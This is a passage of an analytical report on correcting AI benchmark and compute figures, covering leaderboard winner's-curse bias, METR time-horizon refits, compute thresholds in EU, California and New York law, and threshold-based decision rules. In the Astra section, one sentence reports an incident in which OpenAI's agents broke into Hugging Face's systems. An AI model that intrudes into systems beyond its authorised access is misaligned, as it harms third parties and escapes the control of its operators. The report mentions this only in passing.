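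The empirical Bayes version fitted one beta distribution to the scores of all 173 systems and used it as the prior for each. Sample splitting repeatedly ranked the systems on half the tasks and measured how much the top system's score dropped on the other half. It then scaled down the average drop for the full test.

| Method | Average amount subtracted | Bias left | Root mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
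| No correction | 0 | 1.41 | 1.97 |
| Empirical Bayes | 0.32 | 1.10 | 1.75 |
| Standard bootstrap | 0.95 | 0.46 | 1.62 |
| Smaller resamples | 1.20 | 0.21 | 1.55 |
| Sample splitting | 1.35 | 0.06 | 1.64 |

Empirical Bayes removed only 22% of the bias, whereas the smaller resamples removed 85% and sample splitting removed 96%.

Sample splitting left the least bias but didn't have the smallest overall error, because its corrections varied more between leaderboards. Their standard deviation was 0.49 points, compared with 0.29 for the smaller resamples. A user who wants to know how much winning scores are overstated on average might prefer sample splitting, but the smaller resamples were slightly more accurate for a particular winner's score.

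Empirical Bayes looks less bad when judged by overall error. It cut the winner's mean squared error by 21%, compared with 38% for the best method. For second and third place, it was about as accurate as the smaller resamples. Its disadvantage for the winner is probably real, since the gap of 0.20 points in root mean squared error was almost three times its standard error, but the comparison rests on only 100 artificial leaderboards.

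None of the methods made the winner's score precise. Even the best one reduced the typical error only from about 2 points to 1.5. Once most of the bias is gone, the remaining error comes from chance, because the system was tested on only a few hundred tasks.

The comparison also covers only the top five places, while shrinkage is meant to reduce the total error over a whole group. Empirical Bayes might have done well on the total error over all 173 systems, which the simulation doesn't report. But there would have been much less to gain than on Fogliato's ten-question topics, because most systems' raw scores on a 500-task test are already fairly precise.

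### Why did empirical Bayes do so little?

If the prior had been right, empirical Bayes would have left almost no bias in the winner's score, because a correct posterior needs no further correction for selection. The remaining 1.10 points of bias therefore suggest that the prior was wrong for systems near the top.

A likely reason is that one prior had to describe every system on the leaderboard, from very weak to very strong. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the systems average 50% with a spread of 20 points. The beta prior then has the weight of about five imaginary tasks, compared with 472 real ones. It lowers a score of 79% by about 0.3 points, close to the average of 0.32 in the simulation. Any similarly broad prior would also have a small effect.

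Scores at the top of the leaderboard are much more tightly clustered than a smooth beta prior implies. The best seven systems scored between 76.8% and 79.2%, a range not much wider than the standard error of one score. The beta curve continues to 100%, so under this prior a true score of 81% is almost as plausible as one of 78%. The top score therefore looks like a normal result for a very good system, but it is probably a lucky result for a slightly worse one.

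By Tweedie's formula, with a standard error of 1.9 points, a correction of 0.32 points is roughly right if systems become about 9% rarer with each additional point of score. For a correction of 1.41 points to be right, they would have to become about a third rarer with each point.

The empirical Bayes version also ignored the correlation between systems, but this probably doesn't explain why its correction was too small. Shared errors don't affect the ranking, so luck creates smaller differences between systems than the sampling formula implies. Ignoring the correlation would therefore usually shrink the scores too much.

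The crowding explanation is still untested. Xu and colleagues tried only one form of empirical Bayes and limit their conclusion to it. One direct test would repeat the simulation with a more flexible prior that can fall sharply near the top. Another would replace the common average with a prediction based on each system's release date and underlying language model, similar to the regression in Fogliato's method. If either change reduced the bias from about 1.1 points to about 0.2, the single beta prior would be the cause of the extra bias, but if the bias stayed near 1.1, the crowding explanation would be wrong.

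Fitting a prior to the top seven systems alone wouldn't solve the problem. Those systems are in the group because they scored well, so their average already includes some of the luck that the correction is supposed to remove.

### Which method can an analyst use?

Resampling and sample splitting require every system's result on every task. SWE-bench publishes these results, but developers often publish only a total score. An analyst can still use shrinkage in that case, because it needs only the scores, the number of tasks and a reference value. Unlike resampling, shrinkage can also help with a single new score that has no published competitors, if there is a defensible reference value.

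The evidence favors resampling for adjusting the winning score on a large leaderboard when task-level results are available, and shrinkage for estimating a model's accuracy on many small topics. Using both on the same winning score would usually correct for some of the same luck twice.

No method in this comparison corrects faulty tasks. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified, released in February 2026, found tasks whose tests reject correct solutions. If the tests for 20 of the 500 tasks rejected every correct solution, no system that solved tasks honestly could score above 96%. Resampling wouldn't reveal this, because random samples of the tasks would contain the same share of faulty ones on average. Sample splitting would put faulty tasks in both halves, and shrinkage would pull each score toward other scores with the same fault. The only remedy is to find the faulty tasks and repair or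 remove them.

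## What did pooling and noise correction do to METR's time horizons?

METR's time horizons come from curves fitted to results on about 230 tasks, so anything that changes a curve also changes the horizon. For each AI model, METR assumes that the chance of success on a task that takes a skilled person time t is

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

The curve has two parameters. The 50% horizon, h, is the value of t at which p is one half. The slope, β, determines how quickly success becomes less likely as tasks get longer. METR fits each model separately, choosing the h and β that make that model's observed successes and failures most probable. It gives less weight to tasks from large families of similar tasks.

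The same two parameters determine the 80% horizon, which is h × (1/4)^(1/β). For Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, METR estimates a 50% horizon of 11 hours 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of about 70 minutes, which implies a slope β of about 0.6. Thomas Kwa of METR points out that two parameters can't fit the top and bottom of the curve separately. A model that improves on very hard tasks can therefore get a lower 80% horizon.

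### The penalty on slopes

Until March 3, 2026, METR's calculation mistakenly penalized the fit by the square of the slope. Such a penalty works like a prior centered on a slope of zero, which was a poor reference value because it would mean that an AI model does as well on 20-hour tasks as on one-minute tasks.

The penalty made every curve slightly too flat. According to Alexander Barry's analysis for METR, this raised the 50% horizons of strong models and lowered those of weak ones. The formula for the curve shows why. If a model's log-odds of success on one-hour tasks are L, its horizon in hours satisfies

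log h = L / β

A smaller β lengthens the horizon of a strong model, which solves most one-hour tasks and so has a positive L. It shortens the horizon of a weak model, whose L is negative.

Suppose a strong model solves 80% of one-hour tasks, a weak one solves 20%, and both have a slope of 0.6. Their horizons are 10.1 hours and 6.0 minutes. If a penalty lowers both slopes to 0.55 without changing success on one-hour tasks, the horizons become 12.4 hours and 4.8 minutes. An 8% underestimate of the slope therefore makes the strong model's horizon 23% too long and the weak model's 19% too short.

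Removing the penalty cut recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%. It had a smaller effect on the 50% horizons of earlier models but a larger one on their 80% horizons, which the penalty had generally made too low. METR's code still contains the penalty, but with too little weight to have any practical effect.

The mistake also made progress look slightly too fast. Cutting the latest horizon by 20% removes about a third of a doubling from the roughly seven between early 2024 and late 2025, which would lengthen METR's doubling time from 89 days to about 93.

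Shrinkage moved the slopes toward zero and the horizons further apart, because the horizon METR reports depends on one divided by the slope. People usually expect shrinkage to make extreme estimates more moderate, so an analyst who shrinks one parameter should also check how the reported figure changes.

### One slope for every model

Removing the penalty didn't make the slopes reliable. The logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very short tasks, so a few failures on easy tasks can flatten the whole curve. METR showed this by changing Opus 4.6's results so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. The change could only improve its record, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled to over two hours.

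The slope matters especially for the strongest models. METR has too few long tasks to determine well where their curves cross 50%, so a curve that is too flat makes their estimated time horizons too long.

METR then tried shrinking the slopes toward their average instead of zero. To compare the fits, it left out one family of tasks at a time, fitted the curves to the rest, and predicted each model's success on the missing family. The predictions kept improving as METR pulled the slopes closer together, so it gave every model the same slope. This fit had the lowest prediction error of all those compared, on both of METR's measures.

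Using a common slope gives each model's own slope estimate a weight of zero. This is the best choice when the true slopes differ much less than the errors in estimating them. With 20 models, it also replaces 20 noisy slopes with one estimated from all the models' results.

For Opus 4.6, the common slope gives a 50% horizon of about 8.4 hours, 30% below the published value. The lower estimate isn't necessarily closer to the truth, because METR's test measured prediction error across all the models and tasks. A common slope could still be wrong for one model whose success rate really declines more slowly as tasks get longer.

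METR tried about a dozen ways to fit the curve, including some with no fixed shape. Estimates from the reasonable ones varied by a factor of about 1.5 for Opus 4.6's 50% horizon and 2 for its 80% horizon. An unreviewed analysis, *Improving Curve Fitting for AI Capability Time Horizons*, favors a curve that can take any shape as long as success never rises with task length. In its test, that curve's Brier score on held-out data was 8% lower than the logistic curve's. METR tried the same kind of curve but didn't list it among its best performers.

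### One shared curve for converting time into difficulty

In October 2026, UC Berkeley statisticians Nguyen and Fithian repeated the comparison with METR's 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Their paper, *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, scored each fit on 12 measures of held-out prediction. The common slope predicted better than separate slopes on 11 of them.

Three of the 12 measures directly score the 50% horizon, each weighting the tasks differently. The exception, where separate slopes did better, is the one that weights all tasks equally. So the evidence that a common slope predicts success better overall is stronger than the evidence that it improves the headline figure.

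METR's formula assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian then improved on the common slope by replacing this straight line with a flexible curve that all the models share. METR had also tried flexible curves, but it fitted a separate one to each model, and those didn't beat the common slope. With only 228 tasks, there is probably enough data for one flexible curve but not for 26.

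The shared curve is nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so tasks in this range are about equally hard for AI. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore a much smaller improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

Their second version is a full hierarchical model. It estimates how hard each task is for AI from all the models' results, and pulls that estimate toward the difficulty expected for a task of that length. It also allows for similarity within task families and between repeated attempts. If attempts were independent given the task's length, about 60% of the sets of repeated attempts would have been all successes or all failures, but 83% were. For example, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third and always failed on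 another third.

Both versions had better average scores than the common slope on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes, and some of those horizons moved outside METR's original confidence intervals. For the strongest models, the new curves were nearly the same as the common-slope fit, so the reanalysis does little to settle how long the latest models' horizons are.

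The hierarchical model also gives each AI an overall ability score, which doesn't involve human time. After rescaling, these scores matched the logarithms of METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR's chart may therefore show relative ability well even where the minutes and hours on its axis are misleading.

Pooling can go wrong if it treats measurement error as real variation. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* (Moss, 2026) fits a Bayesian model in which tasks of the same length can differ in difficulty. An 80% horizon can then mean either the length at which an AI model solves 80% of tasks of average difficulty or the length at which it solves 80% of all tasks. A commenter from METR compared the two for the newest AI model in the analysis, apparently Claude Opus 4.5. The horizon was about 110 minutes for tasks of average difficulty and 5 minutes for all tasks,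 while METR's own figure was 42 minutes.

A statistician who works with METR had built a similar model and found 80% horizons about twice as long as METR's. The two models' results probably differ because many task lengths are researchers' guesses. The statistician handled guessed lengths separately, but Moss treated all recorded lengths as exact, so errors in the guesses look like differences in difficulty and lower the 80% horizon for all tasks. At 50%, Moss's two definitions give the same horizon, so this problem mainly affects the 80% figures.

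### Leaving out the public tasks

About 15% of METR's tasks are public, so developers could have trained on them. When METR used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5 to 10%, but Opus 4.6's fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes.

Most of the drop came from a handful of tasks in RE-Bench, an entirely public set of AI research problems. On four of its five tasks, Opus 4.5 succeeded in 0 to 50% of attempts, and Opus 4.6 in 86 to 100%.

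This may not be cheating or leakage, even though it looks that way. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained on any of the public tasks, and METR found no sign in simple checks that Opus 4.6 had memorized them. The RE-Bench tasks are optimization problems, which Opus 4.6 seems unusually good at in general. Leaving them out may therefore ignore a real strength, although that one narrow skill adds almost five hours to the horizon.

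### Errors in the task lengths

METR fits its curves as if the human time for each task were exact, although its own checks found large errors in these times. The longest recorded times are more likely to be overestimates than underestimates, for the same reason that the highest benchmark scores are. So when a model solves half of the tasks recorded as 12 hours long, those tasks may really take 8 hours.

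The weight formula gives a rough idea of the effect. Here τ² is the variance of the true task lengths on a logarithmic scale, σ² is the variance of the errors, and m is the average log length. Tasks recorded as having length t have an average true log length of m + w(log t − m). To undo the error, an analyst therefore has to shrink the recorded horizon toward the typical task length:

log(true horizon) ≈ m + w × (log(recorded horizon) − m)

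Suppose the typical task takes 30 minutes, the true lengths have a standard deviation of one order of magnitude, and the errors have a standard deviation of 0.34 orders of magnitude, as for a single timed attempt. The weight is then 0.90, so a recorded horizon of 12 hours corresponds to a true horizon of 8.6 hours, and a recorded 2 hours corresponds to 1.7. The correction is proportionally larger for models whose horizons are further from the typical task length.

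METR tried two corrections on the real data. The simpler one, treating every task longer than 8 hours as an 8-hour task, lowered recent models' 50% horizons by 10 to 15%. Some of that drop would occur even if the original times were right, because shortening tasks shortens horizons. Several models kept horizons above 8 hours, so a few tasks with wildly overestimated times can't be the only reason for the long horizons.

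The other correction, called SIMEX (simulation and extrapolation), has four steps:

1. Estimate how much error the recorded task lengths already contain.
2. Add extra random error to the lengths and refit the curves, 200 times for each amount of extra error.
3. Fit a trend to how the horizon changes as the error grows.
4. Extend the trend backward to estimate the horizon with no error.

Adding as much error as the data already contained raised Opus 4.6's horizon by roughly 56% on the fitted trend, so removing the existing error lowers it by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. When METR repeatedly added the same amount of error, the results for Opus 4.6 ranged from no change to a 150% increase. For leading models in general, METR suggests a reduction of about 30% but can't rule out anything from 0 to 60%. The 80% horizons should probably rise by about 20%, because the errors flatten the curves.

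The table shows Opus 4.6's 50% horizon in hours. The first column for the last three fits comes from the percentage changes METR reported.

| Fit | Uncorrected | Corrected for length errors | Corrected, private tasks only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate slope for each model | 12.0 | 7.6 | 5.3 |
| Common slope | 8.4 | 7.9 | 5.6 |
| Separate slope, success capped at 99.5% | 11.2 | 7.1 | 5.2 |
| Weibull curve (another S-shaped curve) | 11.2 | 6.8 | 5.2 |

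The correction barely changes the common-slope estimate, probably because that slope depends less on the longest tasks, whose lengths are the least certain. The small change also shows that the two adjustments partly correct the same problem, so an analyst shouldn't stack their percentage discounts. Taking 30% off the published 12 hours for the common slope and then 36% for length errors would give 5.3 hours, but making both adjustments in one calculation gives 7.9.

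After the correction, the four fits range from 6.8 to 7.9 hours, compared with 8.4 to 12.0 before. Their closer agreement is encouraging, but all four rely on the same tasks and the same assumptions about the errors, so they could all be wrong in the same way.

SIMEX assumes that each recorded length is the true length plus random error on a logarithmic scale, which statisticians call classical error. This assumption is questionable for the lengths that researchers guessed. If a guess is a cautious best prediction, the true lengths scatter around the guess instead. This is called Berkson error, and it leaves the 50% point of the curve roughly where it was, so SIMEX lowers the horizons too much if many of METR's guesses are of this kind. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another reanalysis of METR's data, finds that classical error inflates the effect it estimates, which is not the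 horizon itself, whereas Berkson error doesn't.

Other corrections would lengthen the horizons. METR ignores failed human attempts when it calculates task lengths, partly because people often failed for irrelevant reasons. Kwa notes that the recorded lengths would increase if an unsuccessful five-hour attempt counted as evidence that the task takes more than five hours. METR also combines successful times with a geometric mean, and an ordinary average would be about 25% higher. Applying only the corrections that lower the horizon will bias the result, even if each correction is reasonable.

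### Was Claude Opus 4.5's horizon too high?

In December 2025, METR announced a 50% time horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, the longest it had published. The announcement, quoted in the forum post *Claude Opus 4.5 achieves 50% time horizon of around 4 hrs 49*, gave a confidence interval of 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR said it would be surprised by a horizon above 20 hours.

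One forum commenter argued that METR's 289-minute estimate for Opus 4.5 was too high because the model hadn't improved nearly as much on other tests. The commenter measured how fast Anthropic's smaller Sonnet models improved from version 4 to 4.5 and assumed the Opus models improved at the same rate. By that standard, Opus 4.5 was about 1.3 months ahead of schedule on the Epoch Capabilities Index and on schedule on SWE-bench, but 4.5 months ahead on METR's 50% horizon. The commenter concluded that 190 to 210 minutes was more realistic.

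This is shrinkage toward a model's other benchmark results, which are often a good reference. But the commenter moved the estimate all or nearly all the way to the reference. METR's interval implies a source error of about 0.27 orders of magnitude. If the reference is 200 minutes and true horizons have a spread of 0.2 orders of magnitude around it, METR's figure should get a weight of 0.36, and the adjusted horizon is 228 minutes.

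The reference also depended on METR's horizons of 75 minutes for Sonnet 4 and 122 minutes for Sonnet 4.5, each uncertain by about a factor of two. METR later repeated the Sonnet 4.5 test on the same tasks with different software and got 164 minutes. Using that figure with the old one for Sonnet 4 raises the reference from 200 minutes to about 336. The same shrinkage would then raise Opus 4.5's horizon to 318 minutes instead of lowering it. Mixing results from two software setups isn't ideal, but the calculation shows how much the discount depended on one noisy measurement.

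The slopes support the commenter more strongly. Opus 4.5's 80% horizon was only 27 minutes, while OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had an 80% horizon of 32 minutes and a 50% horizon of 173 minutes. The two models' horizons imply slopes of 0.58 for Opus 4.5 and 0.82 for the OpenAI model. On one-hour tasks, the curves predict almost the same success rate, 72% for Opus 4.5 and 70% for the OpenAI model. Much of Opus 4.5's lead in 50% horizon therefore came from its flatter curve, and both METR's tests and Nguyen and Fithian's suggest that differences in slope are mostly noise.

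However, Opus 4.5 performed well on long tasks. According to another comment in the discussion, it succeeded on about half of the tasks lasting 4 to 16 hours but only a quarter of those lasting 2 to 4 hours. The shorter group consisted mostly of cybersecurity tasks, so this odd pattern may reflect which topics METR's tasks happened to cover at each length.

In January 2026, METR remeasured Opus 4.5 on its enlarged set of tasks and got 320 minutes, 11% more than before. This seems at first to count against the commenter, because if the first result had been mostly luck, the second would probably have been lower.

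But the second measurement wasn't independent of the first. Of the 228 tasks, 155 came from the old set, although METR had revised some of them. If the old tasks happened to suit Opus 4.5, much of that luck would have carried over.

The new set also raised the horizons of other recent models. Opus 4's rose by 18%, from 86 to 101 minutes. Since the commenter's estimate started from Opus 4, the same reasoning would give about 235 minutes on the new scale instead of 200. METR's figure was 1.45 times the commenter's before the remeasurement and 1.36 times afterward, so the disagreement hardly changed.

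The 320-minute estimate also included the slope penalty that METR removed in March. If removing it lowered Opus 4.5's horizon by the full 20%, the corrected estimate would be 256 minutes, between the commenter's original range and METR's first estimate. This figure doesn't account for errors in the task lengths.

Both positions fit within METR's uncertainty, since the January interval of 170 to 729 minutes includes the commenter's whole range. Kwa wrote the same month that he had "no idea" whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. METR would need about 2.4 times as many independent tasks of the same kind, or roughly 550, for an interval centered on 320 minutes to exclude 200. It would also need better human times for the long tasks, since most of those times are still estimates.

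## When should an adjusted figure decide what to do?

Analysts adjust a figure to bring it closer to the true value on average. But many decisions depend on whether the true value is above some limit, and on how serious a mistake about that would be. So it can be best to act as if the true value is above the limit even when the best estimate is below it.

### A rule for acting under uncertainty

Let p be the probability that the true value is over a threshold. C_act is the cost of acting needlessly, when the true value turns out to be under it. C_miss is the cost of failing to act when the true value is over it. The expected costs are

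acting: (1 − p) × C_act

not acting: p × C_miss

Acting is cheaper when the first is smaller than the second, and solving for p gives

p > C_act / (C_act + C_miss)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, the bar is 50%. It falls to 25% if a miss is three times as bad as a false alarm, to 10% if it is nine times as bad, and to 1% if it is 99 times as bad. Only the ratio matters, so nobody has to put a dollar value on either mistake.

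C_miss should be the extra cost compared with having acted, because precautions cost something even when they are needed. Suppose a precaution costs $1 million and would fully prevent a $2 million loss. A miss then costs $1 million more than acting would have, so the bar for acting is 50%. Someone who used the whole $2 million as C_miss would get 33% and act too often.

The earlier example of a Speculative report of 10²⁷ FLOP shows why the best estimate isn't enough to decide what to do. Adjustment lowers the figure to 9.9 × 10²⁵, just under the 10²⁶ threshold. On the logarithmic scale, the posterior is centered almost exactly on the threshold, with a standard deviation of 0.37, so the probability that the true figure exceeds 10²⁶ is about 49%. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, acting is right whenever that probability is above 10%, so the right decision here is to act. It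 would be right even if a miss were only 5% worse than a false alarm. A summary that said only that the adjusted figure was below the threshold would leave out the nearly even chance that the true figure is above it.

| Evidence used | Probability of exceeding 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|
| Reference value only | 31% |
| Speculative report only | 86% |
| Reference and Speculative report | 49% |
| Reference and Likely report | 69% |
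| Reference and Confident report | 99% |

With a bar of 10%, the reference alone would justify acting, and a Speculative report would reverse that decision only if it were below about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. When a miss is much worse than a false alarm, a poor source often can't change the decision, so its exact discount hardly matters.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

Adjusting reduces the average error and usually prevents false alarms. Suppose 100 models have true compute spread around 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, as in the example, and each has one Speculative report. The table compares three rules for deciding which models exceed 10²⁶ FLOP, with losses in units of one false alarm.

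| Act when | False alarms | Misses | Total cost, equal costs | Total cost, a miss costs 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The raw report is above 10²⁶ | 23.3 | 12.1 | 35 | 132 |
| The adjusted figure is above 10²⁶ | 4.5 | 24.6 | 29 | 226 |
| The probability is above 10% | 64.8 | 0.3 | 65 | 68 |

Comparing the adjusted figure with the threshold cuts false alarms by four-fifths but doubles the misses. This is the best of the three rules if the two mistakes are equally bad. If a miss is nine times as bad as a false alarm, this rule is the worst, and taking the raw reports at face value would be better.

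The third rule uses the same posterior as the second but also accounts for the losses from acting and from failing to act. It acts on 95 of the 100 models, so its total loss is only slightly lower than that of acting on all of them. This is reasonable for a minor step such as asking the developer for more information, but a regulator couldn't reasonably halt 95 projects to catch 31 large ones. Halting a project is far more disruptive and should require a higher probability that the model is large, so the same posterior can justify a request for information without justifying a halt.

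### Where do the legal thresholds lie?

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The provider, usually the developer, must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold or of learning that it will. The provider must also evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against theft and tampering. In August 2026, the Commission gained the power to fine providers for breaches. Amendments that took effect a week earlier delayed other parts of the act but not the duties for general-purpose models, according to Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force*.

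California's threshold is ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It covers developers who have used that much compute and those who have started training and intend to. They must publish a report when they release such a model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, and can face penalties of up to $1 million per violation.

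New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The governor signed it in December 2025 and an amended version in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original version had two tests: more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million in compute costs. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* explains that the final version adopts California's definition of covered models.

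The Speculative report of 10²⁷ FLOP would be enough to conclude that the model exceeds the European threshold of 10²⁵, because the probability that it does is 99.7%. It would not be enough to decide whether the model exceeds California's threshold. Outsiders have disagreed about whether California's threshold applies to anyone. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* states that no current model meets it, while Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok-3 passed it in February 2025.

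### How must providers estimate compute?

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) let providers estimate compute by any method if, in their "best judgement", the result is accurate to within 30% of the reported estimate. Providers should document their assumptions and the uncertainty, and report the figure to the Commission to two significant digits, with a description of the method. The guidelines aren't legally binding, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

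A provider that estimates 8 × 10²⁴ FLOP could therefore have used 1.04 × 10²⁵ and still be within the 30% margin. With any estimate between about 7.7 × 10²⁴ and 1.4 × 10²⁵, the model could be on either side of the threshold. The guidelines don't attach a probability to the margin, but if it were a 90% interval, the source error would be about 0.08 orders of magnitude. With a spread of 0.4 orders of magnitude around the trend, such an estimate would get a weight of 0.96, so providers would have little reason to shrink their own figures.

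A 30% margin is hard to meet without the provider's records. Epoch AI's best grade allows a factor of three. An error in one assumption can easily exceed the 30% margin. In one of the Commission's own worked examples, a model took 370,000 hours on Nvidia H100 chips, and the Commission assumes 50% utilization to calculate 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP. If actual utilization was 30%, the total was 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP, 40% below the estimate.

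The rules on what to count can matter more than the margin. Providers must include the compute they used to generate training data that isn't public. If a provider generates 100 examples and keeps the best ten, it must count the compute for all 100. It can leave out failed experiments, safety tests and the training of a larger model used to teach a smaller one. An accurate outside estimate of the final training run may therefore be well below the legal total.

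California's law specifies no estimation method or tolerated error, but it requires the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, starting by January 2027. The department must consider whether developers can tell before training that the law will cover them, and must aim for definitions "verifiable by parties other than the frontier developer". Verification is difficult in Europe too. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the European Commission's research service, discusses the problem of checking both the training runs that developers declare and those that they don't. A summary in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models* also notes the need for standard methods.

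European law puts most of the burden of uncertainty on the provider. The Commission expects providers to estimate compute before the main training run, and to notify it if they can foresee that the model is "reasonably likely" to meet the threshold. If the estimate is below the threshold, they should keep monitoring compute. A provider over the threshold can argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, but it must supply the evidence, and its duties continue while the Commission decides. The process sets no numerical bar for treating a model as risky, but presuming that it is until the provider shows otherwise has much the same effect as a low bar.

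### A decision based on what was possible

On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not "rule out" that Astra, which it later released as GPT-6 Astra, had reached the Critical level of cyber capability. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) defines a model as Critical if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had classified its earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, as High at most.

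The evidence was preliminary, but OpenAI acted immediately. It tightened security, monitored all agents that used Astra, and paused internal Astra work that didn't yet meet the stricter requirements. It also planned to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). On August 18, OpenAI still wrote only that Astra "may meet" the Critical threshold, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

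An analyst who pulled Astra's first results toward those of earlier models might well have put the best estimate below Critical. OpenAI instead based its response on a level the model could plausibly have reached. The announcement gives no probability and no estimate of the harm from a wrong decision, so outsiders can't tell how low a probability OpenAI would have acted on. OpenAI cited expert assessments and strong results in its own tests, but it also used the phrase "cannot rule out", which taken literally would justify action at any probability above zero.

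OpenAI then gathered more evidence. Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests how well a model can develop attacks from known flaws, but OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen the answers in training. It built a new test from 20 serious, more recently disclosed flaws in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol there, and it also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra broke out of a browser's protections and gained full control of a hardened operating system.

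On September 1, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) concluded that the model did meet the Critical threshold. The new test used different questions, so leaked answers to the old ones couldn't have inflated the result. But OpenAI designed the new test, chose the evidence and made the final classification, so this wasn't an independent confirmation.

The outcome supports the early response but doesn't show that the bar was right. With a bar of 10%, most alarms near the bar should turn out to be false, so a developer that never had a false alarm would probably be waiting too long.

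The delay caused by acting early is also hard to determine. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release. It also paused some training for two weeks, but attributes that pause to an earlier incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. It held back one large training run until August 28. These delays overlap, and OpenAI doesn't say how much came from the Critical classification alone.

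### How can an adjustment mislead?

The raw report in the 10²⁷ example is fixed, but the analyst chooses the reference and the spread. A developer who wants to show that the model is under 10²⁶ FLOP could lower the reference from 6.3 × 10²⁵ to 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP, perhaps by arguing that many leading models use less compute than the trend suggests, and halve the spread to 0.2. Both changes together reduce the probability of exceeding the threshold from 49% to 0.4%. A critic who raised the reference by the same factor and kept the original spread would get 82%.

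Both could describe their calculation as standard statistics without misstating the report. This discretion is easy to miss because the result looks more objective than an openly stated opinion.

Shrinkage may also discount reports most in the cases where a warning matters most. Under a bell curve, a large break from the trend is almost impossible. In the example, the posterior probability that true compute was above 10²⁷ is only 0.3%. Suppose the analyst had started with a 5% chance that the developer had jumped ahead, with true compute in that case centered on 10²⁷. After the same report, the probability of exceeding 10²⁷ would be 5%. This change would barely move the adjusted figure, but it would reverse a decision that depends on whether the probability exceeds 1%.

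European law lets a provider argue that its model isn't among the most advanced, and the provider can submit forecasts of the model's benchmark results as support. Those forecasts are reference values chosen by an interested party. To limit the risk of relying on them, the Commission can reject the argument, and it can reverse an acceptance if the facts change or turn out to have been wrong. It also doesn't accept a provider's safeguards as a reason to exempt a model, because they reduce the risk the model poses without changing its capabilities.

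### What should accompany an adjusted figure?

The best protection is to fix the rule before the report arrives. The rule should include the reference, the spread, the error for each grade of source, and the cost ratio. Ideally, someone with no stake in the outcome chooses the reference. If the analyst later finds a good reason to change the rule, they should publish the results under both versions.

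Readers also need the raw figure. If they see only the adjusted one, they can't undo a poor adjustment and may shrink the figure a second time. A record for the 10²⁷ example could be quite short:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Raw report | 10²⁷ FLOP, graded Speculative (σ = 0.91) |
| Reference and spread | 6.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, τ = 0.4 |
| Weight on the report | 0.16 |
| Adjusted figure | 9.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, 90% interval 2.5 × 10²⁵ to 4.0 × 10²⁶ |
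| Probability of exceeding 10²⁶ | 49% |
| Cost ratio and bar | 9 to 1, so 10% |
| Decision | Act |

The record should also cite the past errors that support each variance, from similar sources for σ and from similar references for τ. If there is no such evidence, the variance should be labeled a guess, because readers can't otherwise tell it from a measured one in the formula.

Sensitivity tests show whether such guesses matter. In the example, spreads from 0.2 to 0.8 give probabilities from 23% to 70%, all above the 10% bar, so varying the spread alone doesn't change the decision. Lowering the reference to 2.5 × 10²⁵ with the original spread gives 18%, which is still above the bar. The probability drops below the bar only when the analyst both lowers the reference and halves the spread. A test that varied one assumption at a time would therefore make the decision look more secure than it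 is.

Analysts can use past decisions to check whether their probabilities are reliable. If an analyst has given 20 models a 10% chance of exceeding a threshold, about two should turn out to exceed it. If the probabilities were right and the cases independent, six or more would exceed it only about once in 90 times. Few developers publish the figures needed for such checks, but providers include their own estimates in the notifications they send to the Commission. The Commission could compare these with earlier outside figures and publish the typical errors without naming any model, which would give analysts much better evidence for σ.

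### When is a second measurement worth the wait?

Suppose a second, independent report of Confident quality could be available in a month. With a bar of 10%, it would reverse the decision to act on the 10²⁷ example only if its estimate were below about 3.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, which has about a 15% chance of happening. On average, having the report before deciding would reduce losses by just 9% of the loss from a false alarm.

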